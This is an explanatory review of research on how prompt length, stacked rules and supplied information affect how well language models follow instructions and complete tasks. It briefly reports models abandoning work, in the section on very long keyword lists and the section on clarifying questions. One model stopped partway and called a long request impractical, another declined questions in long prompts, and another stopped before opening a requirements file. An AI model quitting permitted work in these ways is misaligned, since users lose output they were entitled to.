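A developer who adds rules over several months may create combinations that no answer could satisfy. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash random sets of 1 to 20 rules from a pool of 22. The rules covered things like format, length, vocabulary and required sections, and a program checked whether the answers followed each one.

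The models followed a single rule about 96% of the time. When given 20 rules, Claude followed an average of 60% of them, Gemini 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

The researchers left in impossible combinations of rules because real prompts may contain them too. One rule required the answer to be in JSON, a strict data format, which made it impossible to follow nine of the other rules, including those requiring section headings. A prompt with 20 rules contains nearly the whole pool, so it usually includes the JSON rule and about eight of the nine rules that conflict with it. A model that answers in JSON can follow at most about 12 of the 20. The decline therefore reflects contradictions in the prompts as well as limits in the models.

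In one of Anand and Chattaraj's examples, GPT-5-mini received eight rules and answered in valid JSON, which prevented it from including the required closing summary line and section heading. It also broke a rule to write only in lower case. Anand and Chattaraj attribute that failure to the JSON too, but JSON can be entirely lower-case, so the model could have followed the rule.

The researchers looked for rules that were logically compatible but conflicted in practice. They tested every pair and compared how often a model followed both rules with the rate expected from how often it followed each separately. When they asked for exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions, no answer had both, although an answer could include both. They estimated that about 12% of the possible pairs conflicted this way, but their 95% interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6%, which excludes that estimate.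 They acknowledge that the count depends on the statistical rule they used. The conflicts were only loosely similar across models, with rank correlations between 0.23 and 0.28.

Rewriting the rules helped the weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 grouped related rules, merged those that overlapped, and added a note on which should take priority in a conflict. For prompts with 8 to 20 rules, this raised the share of rules followed by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini. The share fell by 1.2 points for Claude, which could easily be chance.

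Some of the gain may come from better choices about which rules to break. If following the JSON rule means breaking eight others, a note giving those eight priority raises the score without making the model better at following instructions. The note would still be useful to a developer, but the developer could get the same benefit by deciding which of the conflicting rules matter more and deleting the rest.

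### The arithmetic of long lists

Adding compatible rules can also make an answer more likely to break at least one. Suppose a model follows each of 20 rules 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it follows all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one answer in three would break at least one rule.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) measured how often essays followed every rule they were given. Five rules were the same each time, including a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence. The others named words to include or avoid. Each measured figure in the table comes from 160 essays. The first row is calculated, and shows how often essays would follow every rule if they followed each one independently 98% of the time.

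| | All 10 rules (%) | All 20 rules (%) | All 40 rules (%) | All 80 rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated, 98% per rule | 82 | 67 | 45 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 75 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 83 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 59 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 | 9 | 1 |

The measured rates fall faster than the simple calculation predicts. If Sonnet 5 had stayed as reliable as it was with ten rules, it would have followed all 40 in 77% of essays, but it did so in 24%. The rules must therefore have become harder to follow as more were added, even though the extra rules were mostly simpler than the original five. One possible reason is that the model has fewer ways to write an essay of fixed length when dozens of words are required and dozens are forbidden.

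Changing the layout of the rules did not solve the problem. Eliav tested formatted lists, plain text, prose and tables, and none was reliably best. In the tests with 160 rules, moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash. When the rules were in prose or tables, Gemini Flash sometimes returned only a fragment of its reasoning about whether it had obeyed them, instead of an essay.

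### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested the assumption that models follow each rule independently of the others. She gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules at a time and excluded impossible combinations. One prompt asked for a short essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs, using words of no more than eight letters. Even a single rule was difficult, with an average success rate of about 71%.

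With each additional rule, the average chance of following any particular rule fell to about 92% of its previous value, reaching 41% at eight rules. Compliance fell about twice as fast for rules about the structure of the whole text as for rules about words, perhaps because a model only has to include a required word once but must keep track of a paragraph count or sentence pattern until the end.

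Failures on different rules had an average correlation of only 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always occur together. Some correlation is unavoidable because an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on the count. Vasileva concludes that conflicts between particular pairs of rules explain little of the decline. Anand and Chattaraj's prompts, by contrast, included incompatible rules.

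On average, the models followed each rule 41% of the time, and they followed all eight in 5.7% of cases. Multiplying the 41% average across eight rules gives less than 0.1%, which is misleading because the average combines very different models. A model that follows each rule 90% of the time will follow all eight 43% of the time, so a couple of strong models can supply most of the successes.

Some models also scored low partly because they left out the markers Vasileva had asked them to put around the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro included them only 47% of the time. When the markers were missing, the program checked the whole response, which could include text that was not part of the essay.

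Telling the models to plan first did not increase the number of rules they could handle. Letting them correct their work, or taking the best of five attempts, raised that number by only one or two.

An overloaded prompt may still produce a good answer to the main task. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing Python functions under one to six style rules, such as a maximum line length. As the number of rules rose, fewer programs followed all of them, but the share that passed their tests stayed fairly stable. A model used as a judge may miss the broken rules. On one set of writing tasks with five rules each, a program found that 57% of the answers followed all five, while GPT-4o judged that 82% did.

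### Hundreds of keywords

Models can follow many more instructions at once when the instructions are simpler. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model writes a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words, each counted as one instruction. The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the words when there were 500. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were nearly perfect up to about 150 words, while some smaller models started omitting words after a few dozen.

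Models were more likely to omit words near the end of the list, especially in lists of about 150 to 200 words. Vasileva found that position had almost no effect with 12 rules or fewer, so moving an important rule to the top of a short prompt is unlikely to help. Some reasoning models also took much longer to respond when the list was longer. o3's average response time rose from 26 seconds with 10 words to 220 seconds with 250.

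Newer models have done better on this test. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated it in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Some models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the lists to thousands. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words in a list of 5,000.

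Arize concludes that prompts can now contain far more detailed instructions, but adds that including required words is only a proxy for following other kinds of rules. That caution matters because GPT-5.5 was also the best model in Vasileva's study, yet it followed all the rules less than half the time once there were seven. Adding a keyword to a report rarely displaces another, since the report can grow to fit both. But a sentence added to include a required word can break a rule about length or paragraph structure.

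Arize also uses a different measure, the share of required words included, so a report that scores 99% can still lack 50 of 5,000 required words. That may be good enough for vocabulary, but not for safety rules that must all be followed.

Very long lists of instructions also caused problems other than missed instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway, with an explanation that the request was impractical. Arize had to remove words that together triggered Claude's safety filter.

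The number of rules a prompt can safely include depends on whether they constrain the same features of the answer and whether an occasional failure is acceptable. A program can check a word limit or a file format after the model writes the answer, which leaves the model with fewer rules to track.

### Length without content

A long prompt usually contains more rules and more distractions than a short one, so researchers have to separate the effects of these from the effect of length itself. Earlier work, including a 2023 study by Shi and others, found that irrelevant text could distract models and impair their reasoning. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), who cite this work in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, wanted to know whether length would still matter without the distraction.

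In one study, researchers split problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming into the question and the information needed to answer it, then put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the two. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the problems word for word, to check that the models could still find the information. At the greatest length, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

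Essays could still distract a model that had found the right passage, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. Accuracy still fell, though less than with essays. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, Llama's accuracy fell by 48 points on a task that involved adding three numbers from a list. Moving the information next to the question did not remove the losses.

In the strictest test, they blocked the model from using the filler, so it could process only the original problem, but the problem's two halves had position numbers thousands of tokens apart. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

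| Model and task | Accuracy with no filler (%) | Change with 3,750 blocked tokens | Change with 30,000 blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 86.1 | −1.7 | −19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 62.8 | −11.3 | −21.1 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 64.5 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 53.8 | −4.7 | −11.8 |

Distraction cannot explain these losses. Du and colleagues link them to earlier research suggesting that models get too little training on using information at distant positions.

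Larger commercial models were usually less affected, although the researchers could test them only by adding blank space. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6. Claude's results call for more caution. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may have declined to answer or answered in a format the scoring program missed. Its figures for two other tasks are identical at every length, which suggests a copying error.

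Newer models can look up facts in much longer texts. In a second experiment, Eliav filled prompts with descriptions of invented places, guilds and creatures, and asked about individual details. All five models answered at least 98% of these questions correctly when prompts had up to about 64,000 tokens. Some results became erratic in longer prompts. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 38% of the time when the descriptions were in plain text and at least 82% of the time in the other three layouts. When questions contained a false statement about the text, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to answer 15% of them at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000.

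Looking up a fact is easier than reasoning with it, and Du and colleagues found that longer prompts reduced accuracy even when models could recite the relevant text. They had the model copy out the relevant information, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. In prompts padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model copies the right information, and it requires a second request.

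### Repeating the whole prompt

Making a prompt longer can also improve answers. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, sent seven models the same prompt twice in one message and told them not to reason first. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of the 70 model-test combinations and significantly reduced it in none.

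The researchers used a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. If repetition had no effect, 70 tests at that threshold would produce three or four false gains and about as many false losses, so chance cannot explain the result.

The likely reason is that these models process a prompt from left to right, so they cannot take later words into account when processing earlier ones. If a multiple-choice prompt lists the options before the question, the model can use the question to process the options only in the second copy. As this explanation predicts, the gains were larger when the options came first.

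The most striking result came from a task designed to show the effect. Given a list of 50 names followed by a request for the 25th, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered correctly 21% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. With only one copy, the model processes the names before it reaches the request, so it cannot use the request when processing them.

Leviathan and colleagues also added full stops until the prompt was as long as the repeated version. This did not improve accuracy, so the benefit came from reading the content again. Repeating only part of the prompt may not be enough. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), repeating just the question neither helped nor hurt on three sets of reading and general-knowledge questions. This may be because the model still read the passage only once.

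When the researchers told the models to think step by step, repetition made much less difference. It produced 5 significant gains, 1 loss and 22 results with no clear change. A model that reasons in writing often starts by restating parts of the request, so it already gets some of the benefit. Repetition is most useful with a fast model that has to answer immediately. It usually did not slow responses, although very long prompts took longer on Claude. A developer who pays for input also pays for the second copy.

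### When length is to blame

Extra tokens can help, do nothing or do harm, depending on what they contain and how many there are. The smallest addition in Du and colleagues' blocked-token test was 3,750 tokens, at which two small models lost about 2 points on GSM8K. A role, a request to take more time and a couple of short examples usually add a few hundred tokens at most. When such an addition does harm, as roles did to rule-following in Ji and colleagues' tests, length is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Weinberger and Hozez found that merely restating the task hardly changed how much coding agents reasoned.

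Length is a more plausible cause when a small model receives many thousands of tokens, as it may after a long conversation or when a program adds whole documents to every request. Even then, the prompt may contain other problems. When Anand and Chattaraj added extra text to prompts containing 20 rules, the share of rules that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed fell from 63% to 49%. Length may not explain the drop, because sorting the same rules by category, without adding text, lowered the share to 50%. The other two models did slightly better with either change.

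A developer can test whether a passage's content or its length is making answers worse by replacing it with neutral text of the same length. If the answers improve, something in the passage, such as a rule that conflicts with the request, was the cause. If they improve only when the neutral text is removed too, the prompt was too long for that model and task.

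## Additions that supply missing information

The best argument for a longer prompt is that a short one often leaves out something the model needs. A model cannot work out from general knowledge that a particular company writes dates with the day before the month, or that a certain shop rounds its bills to the nearest cent.

An addition to a prompt supplies information if it changes which answers count as correct, or gives a fact that helps the model reach a correct one. For example, a competent person would learn something new about the task from "Round the total to two decimal places." They would learn nothing from "be very precise," which is exhortation because it asks for a better answer without changing what a good answer would be.

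### One request in three versions

Suppose someone sends a model this request:

> Write a Python function that turns a date string into a date.

The string 03/04/2026 means 4 March in the United States and 3 April in Britain, and the request gives no clue which is right. A second version adds a role and an effort instruction:

> You are a senior Python engineer. Take your time. Write a Python function that turns a date string into a date.

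A third version adds the input formats, the error behaviour and one test:

> Write a Python function `parse_date(text)` that returns a `datetime.date`. Accept only DD/MM/YYYY and YYYY-MM-DD. Raise `ValueError` for any other input, including impossible dates such as 31/02/2026. For example, `parse_date("03/04/2026")` must return `date(2026, 4, 3)`.

| Question | Request alone | With role and "take your time" | With formats, errors and a test |
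|---|---|---|---|
| Is 03/04/2026 in March or April? | Open | Open | April |
| Which other formats are valid? | Open | Open | Only YYYY-MM-DD |
| What should happen with 31/02/2026? | Open | Open | Raise `ValueError` |
| Should the result include a time of day? | Open | Open | No |

A careful engineer might notice the ambiguities and mention them, but no amount of care would reveal where the dates came from.

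A test with 25/12/2026 would be much weaker. Because 25 cannot be a month, a function that tried the American order first and then the British one would pass the test but still read 03/04/2026 as 4 March. Even the third version leaves a small gap, because Python's standard date-reading function also accepts 3/4/2026 for the first format. A user who wants to reject dates without the zeros would need to add a test for that.

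The third version follows most of the advice in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2026), which recommends stating the conditions that inputs and results must meet, describing their format, covering special cases and adding sample runs. The paper also recommends "must" over "should" for required behaviour, which makes it clear to the model that the behaviour is not optional.

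### What real requests leave out

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer named the bug or feature and added little else. Only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were this sparse. When researchers use such benchmarks to test the effect of adding a role or an instruction to try hard, they therefore start from a much fuller request than most people write.

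Even carefully written prompts can leave out necessary information. *TestJack* (2026) reports an audit of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose authors wrote the prompts from scratch and reviewed them. In 29 of the 113 tasks, the prompt omitted a requirement that most otherwise successful models missed. In two cases the auditors studied closely, the prompt had two coherent readings, and the reference solution followed one of them.

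Kim and colleagues tested which omissions matter by removing one kind of information at a time from 381 benchmark tasks. For bug fixes, the most valuable information was what the program should do instead. Removing it lowered the success rate by an average of 8.0 points, a significant drop in all four models tested. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the user's system and other background lowered it by only 1.8 points in total, with no significant drop at any stage.

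For new features, stating why the user wanted the feature added an average of 3.4 points, but the effect was significant in only one model. Rewriting formal issue reports in a casual style, with the same information, had no significant effect.

One likely reason for the contrast is that an agent can often reproduce a bug by running the program, but cannot discover what the user wants the program to do instead. The four models were not the strongest available, and a stronger one might infer the desired behaviour more often.

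*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that 65% of 112 underspecified SWE-bench issues lacked information about the specific error, the most common gap. This is consistent with the small value of reproduction steps in RealSWE, because every RealSWE request described the failure.

### Information and wording in beginners' prompts

A prompt can fail because it lacks information or because of how it is worded. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance Beats Style*, separated these explanations using 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw a function's name, its inputs and a few test cases, and described in words what the function should do. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model wrote the function from the description, without access to the tests. If the function failed, the student could revise the prompt or give up.

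One task was to calculate a grocery bill with tax. A student described every step except the rounding. In one test, with $14.43 of groceries and 7% tax, the function returned 15.4401 instead of the expected 15.44. The student added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, and the next function passed.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers collected 953 prompts, taking the first and last from each student's attempts at a problem. They marked the terms for 12 programming concepts and replaced them with alternatives that students had used, one concept at a time. GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models then wrote code from the original and altered prompts. Replacing unusual terms with standard ones did not reliably improve the code.

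Some replacements in the other direction did harm, mainly when the new word had a different meaning, so the losses came more from wrong information than from poor style. Calling a list a "set" lowered success in all three models, because a set is a different type of data in Python. Writing "print" instead of "return" did too, because printing a result displays it without passing it back to the program.

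To test the effect of the information in a prompt, experts listed the facts, or "clues", that a prompt should contain for each of 33 problems. They then recorded which clues each student included across 290 series of attempts. The table shows how often students' final prompts led to correct code.

| Model | Success with all clues (%) | Success with at least one clue missing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 90 | 29 |
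| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 46 |

Students stopped when code-davinci-002 succeeded, so their final prompts were partly selected for working on that model. This makes the results for the other models useful.

Only the half of the study about wording was an experiment. The experts chose the clues partly by looking at successful prompts, so some of the link between clues and success comes from how the clues were chosen. Students who omitted a clue may also have had a harder problem or written a worse description in other ways.

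Individual students' revisions provide some further evidence. On the grocery problem, most students succeeded on their second attempt after adding the clue about rounding. Students whose revisions led back to an earlier failure eventually solved the problem in 30% of cases, compared with 72% for the others. Two-thirds of the revisions in these loops only reworded existing clues or changed their level of detail.

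A prompt that contains all the necessary information can still fail if its wording is ambiguous. In one task, a function received a dictionary called `planets` and had to add up the masses of the planets in it. A student wrote "If the key is a planet", and the model checked whether each key was in `planets`, which is true of every key.

### A small test of checklists

*Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short, vague prompts with versions expanded using a checklist of rules, context and answer format. A third version told the model to ask questions before answering. The study used eight tasks, two of each of four types, with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which produced 72 answers, or 24 per kind of prompt. Each answer received a score from 0 to 8 for completeness, correctness, compliance and clarity.

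| Type of task | Vague prompt | Checklist prompt | Questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4.67 | 7.83 | 5.50 |
| Planning | 5.50 | 7.17 | 6.50 |
| Summarising | 6.00 | 7.67 | 7.67 |
| Explaining | 6.50 | 7.33 | 7.00 |
| All | 5.67 | 7.50 | 6.67 |

The largest gain was in coding, where the checklist prompt scored higher in all six comparisons. Ghosh describes the underlying task as the same in each condition, but the vague prompt didn't specify it. That prompt was "Generate code for user input," while the checklist version asked for a Python program that reads a string and checks whether it is a palindrome, ignoring spaces and capitalization.

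The coding result therefore shows that a model writes a more acceptable program when the prompt specifies which program to write. It does not measure the benefit of restructuring a request that already contains the necessary facts. The scoring was also subjective, with no independent raters blind to which prompt had produced each answer. The checklist allowed for a role, but none of the paper's sample prompts includes one, so the gains are not evidence that roles help.

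The checklist prompts were longer than the vague ones, but their specific requests usually led to shorter answers. Prompt and answer together averaged 683 tokens for the checklist prompts and 962 for the vague ones. In an extreme case, Grok wrote 4,676 tokens for the vague coding prompt and 179 for the checklist version.

### Using researchers' codebooks as prompts

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) ran a stronger test that kept the task the same. They used codebooks, the instructions researchers give to people who sort text into categories. One codebook covered promises in messages between players of an economic game. The other two covered levels of strategic thinking, which depend on how far a player reasons about what others will do. The correct answer was the category that two human annotators had agreed on.

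The researchers first varied how much of the codebook the prompt contained, then varied the format, framing and wording of the shortest and fullest versions. The table shows accuracy for the strongest and smallest of the four models, with reasoning off.

| Task | Model | One-line instructions (%) | Full codebook text (%) | Full text and worked examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | GPT-5.4 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 88.2 |
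| Promises | Qwen3.5 9B | 64.1 | 63.3 | 78.5 |
| Strategic thinking, voting game | GPT-5.4 | 47.4 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| Strategic thinking, voting game | Qwen3.5 9B | 53.1 | 70.8 | 82.8 |
| Strategic thinking, coordination games | GPT-5.4 | 49.6 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| Strategic thinking, coordination games | Qwen3.5 9B | 38.8 | 64.4 | 68.2 |

Detail mattered most when the model had to learn the categories from the prompt. "Promise" is an ordinary word, so defining it added almost nothing, but examples helped by showing how annotators treated particular messages. The levels of strategic thinking are technical categories, and the model could not apply them well from a one-line request. Worked examples can also supply information in other ways. In CodeSense, some of them included values from the program in question.

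The overall accuracy of 82% to 88% in the abstract is GPT-5.4's range. The other three models scored between 68% and 87% with the full codebook and examples. The smaller models also did best on the voting-game task when the prompt had the full category definitions but little or none of the background.

Format and framing had few significant effects once the full codebook was in the prompt, and assigning a role alone had no significant effect in any model. GPT-5.4 gained about 3 points in some tests from an introductory sentence that named the setting, such as a public goods game. The researchers classed that sentence as framing, but it also contained information. Translating the instructions into another language and back changed accuracy by less than a point when the prompt had no examples.

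Extra reasoning did not reliably make up for missing content. With one-line instructions, setting GPT-5.4's reasoning to high raised accuracy by 9.5 points on promises and 19.7 on the coordination games, but lowered it by 11.5 on the voting game. On both strategic tasks, the full codebook without reasoning worked better than reasoning without the codebook. Once GPT-5.4 had the codebook, reasoning made no significant difference.

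Promises were an exception. For them, reasoning with one line of instructions beat the full definitions without reasoning by 8.5 points. Reasoning apparently helps more when the model already knows the concept. The researchers changed the effort setting, so these results do not show the effect of adding a sentence such as "take your time" to the prompt.

This setting was favourable for codebooks because the messages came from games with fixed rules, the instructions were unusually detailed, and the researchers excluded messages that the annotators disagreed on. Definitions may help less when the categories are vague.

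### Information the model already has

Adding correct information to a prompt can be useless if the model would have acted on it anyway. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They tested how often models met each requirement when the prompt stated it and when it did not.

In 41.1% of cases, models met a requirement at least 98% of the time even though the prompt didn't state it. This was true for 70.7% of format requirements but only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. It was true for 65.2% of requirements taken from developers' own prompts, so many of the instructions developers write may be unnecessary.

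Stating every requirement made models less reliable at following them. Models followed a single requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% when the prompt stated 19 at once. When a program chose which requirements to state, Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better with prompts more than 40% shorter.

Leaving a requirement unstated is also risky, because a new version of the model may stop meeting it. When models changed, unstated requirements were almost twice as likely as stated ones to show a drop of more than 20% in how often they were met. For example, GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48% less likely than the May version to make its answers easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this. A developer can test an unstated requirement after each update and add it to the prompt only if the model stops meeting it.

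Instruction files for coding agents often contain facts that the agent can find for itself, which may help explain why Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant gain from them. Their main test also left little for a file to add, because a language model had rewritten each task description to include the expected behaviour and a precise specification, the information that mattered most in RealSWE. Khatri attributed several near misses to a lack of skill, which more facts cannot fix.

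The difficulty of a task affects how much detail is useful in a prompt. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) tested coding prompts that ranged from no description to a full account of the solution. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved about 86% of the problems with either the original or the most detailed prompts. On 60 parallel-programming problems, it solved 66.7% with the original prompts and 96.7% with the most detailed ones.

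The second result greatly overstates what a user could gain. GPT-4.1 wrote the detailed prompts from the reference solutions, and the researchers edited or regenerated 19 of the 60 until the same Qwen model usually solved the problems. Many of these prompts explained the method step by step, so a user would have needed to know much of the solution to write one.

### When exhortation helps

Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt helped the model they tested, even though the phrase contains no facts about the problem. Without it, the model would have answered immediately. Such encouragement can therefore help when it leads the model to take a useful step it would have skipped.

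Roles are a less clear-cut exception. In Hu and colleagues' tests, expert roles improved the format and style of some answers. A role can suggest who the reader is or what tone is suitable, so it may supply some missing information. In the date example, "You are a developer at a British bank" would make the April reading more likely, but "British dates, day first" would do so more reliably and without the rest of the role.

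Adding information to a prompt helps when the model lacks it, cannot easily find it and can use it. Exhortation can also help, but its benefit depends on the model's default behavior and can disappear when that behavior changes. A new model still needs information such as a company's date format.

### When the user does not know what is missing

People often omit a requirement because they have not noticed there is a choice to make. A model can help by asking questions before it starts. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client who knew the full requirements, and then had to build the software without further help.

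The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, produced software that passed every test in 67 of the 100 tasks. It scored 87.5% on a separate quiz about what the client wanted. Models that understood the requirements better also tended to build better software, with a correlation of 0.89, but a stronger model would probably do well at both. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores suggests that it sometimes understood a requirement but failed to implement it, though a single error was enough to fail a task.

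Asking questions was less successful in Ghosh's small study. Answers to the coding prompts scored only 0.83 points higher than with the vague prompts. Grok sometimes asked relevant questions but then drifted off task. An agent may also fail to look for available information, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when it stopped before opening a requirements file.

A user can ask the model to list the choices it would otherwise have to guess. For the date function, a useful list would include whether the day or month comes first and how to handle invalid dates. The user can then specify these choices in a sentence or two, without having to anticipate them all.
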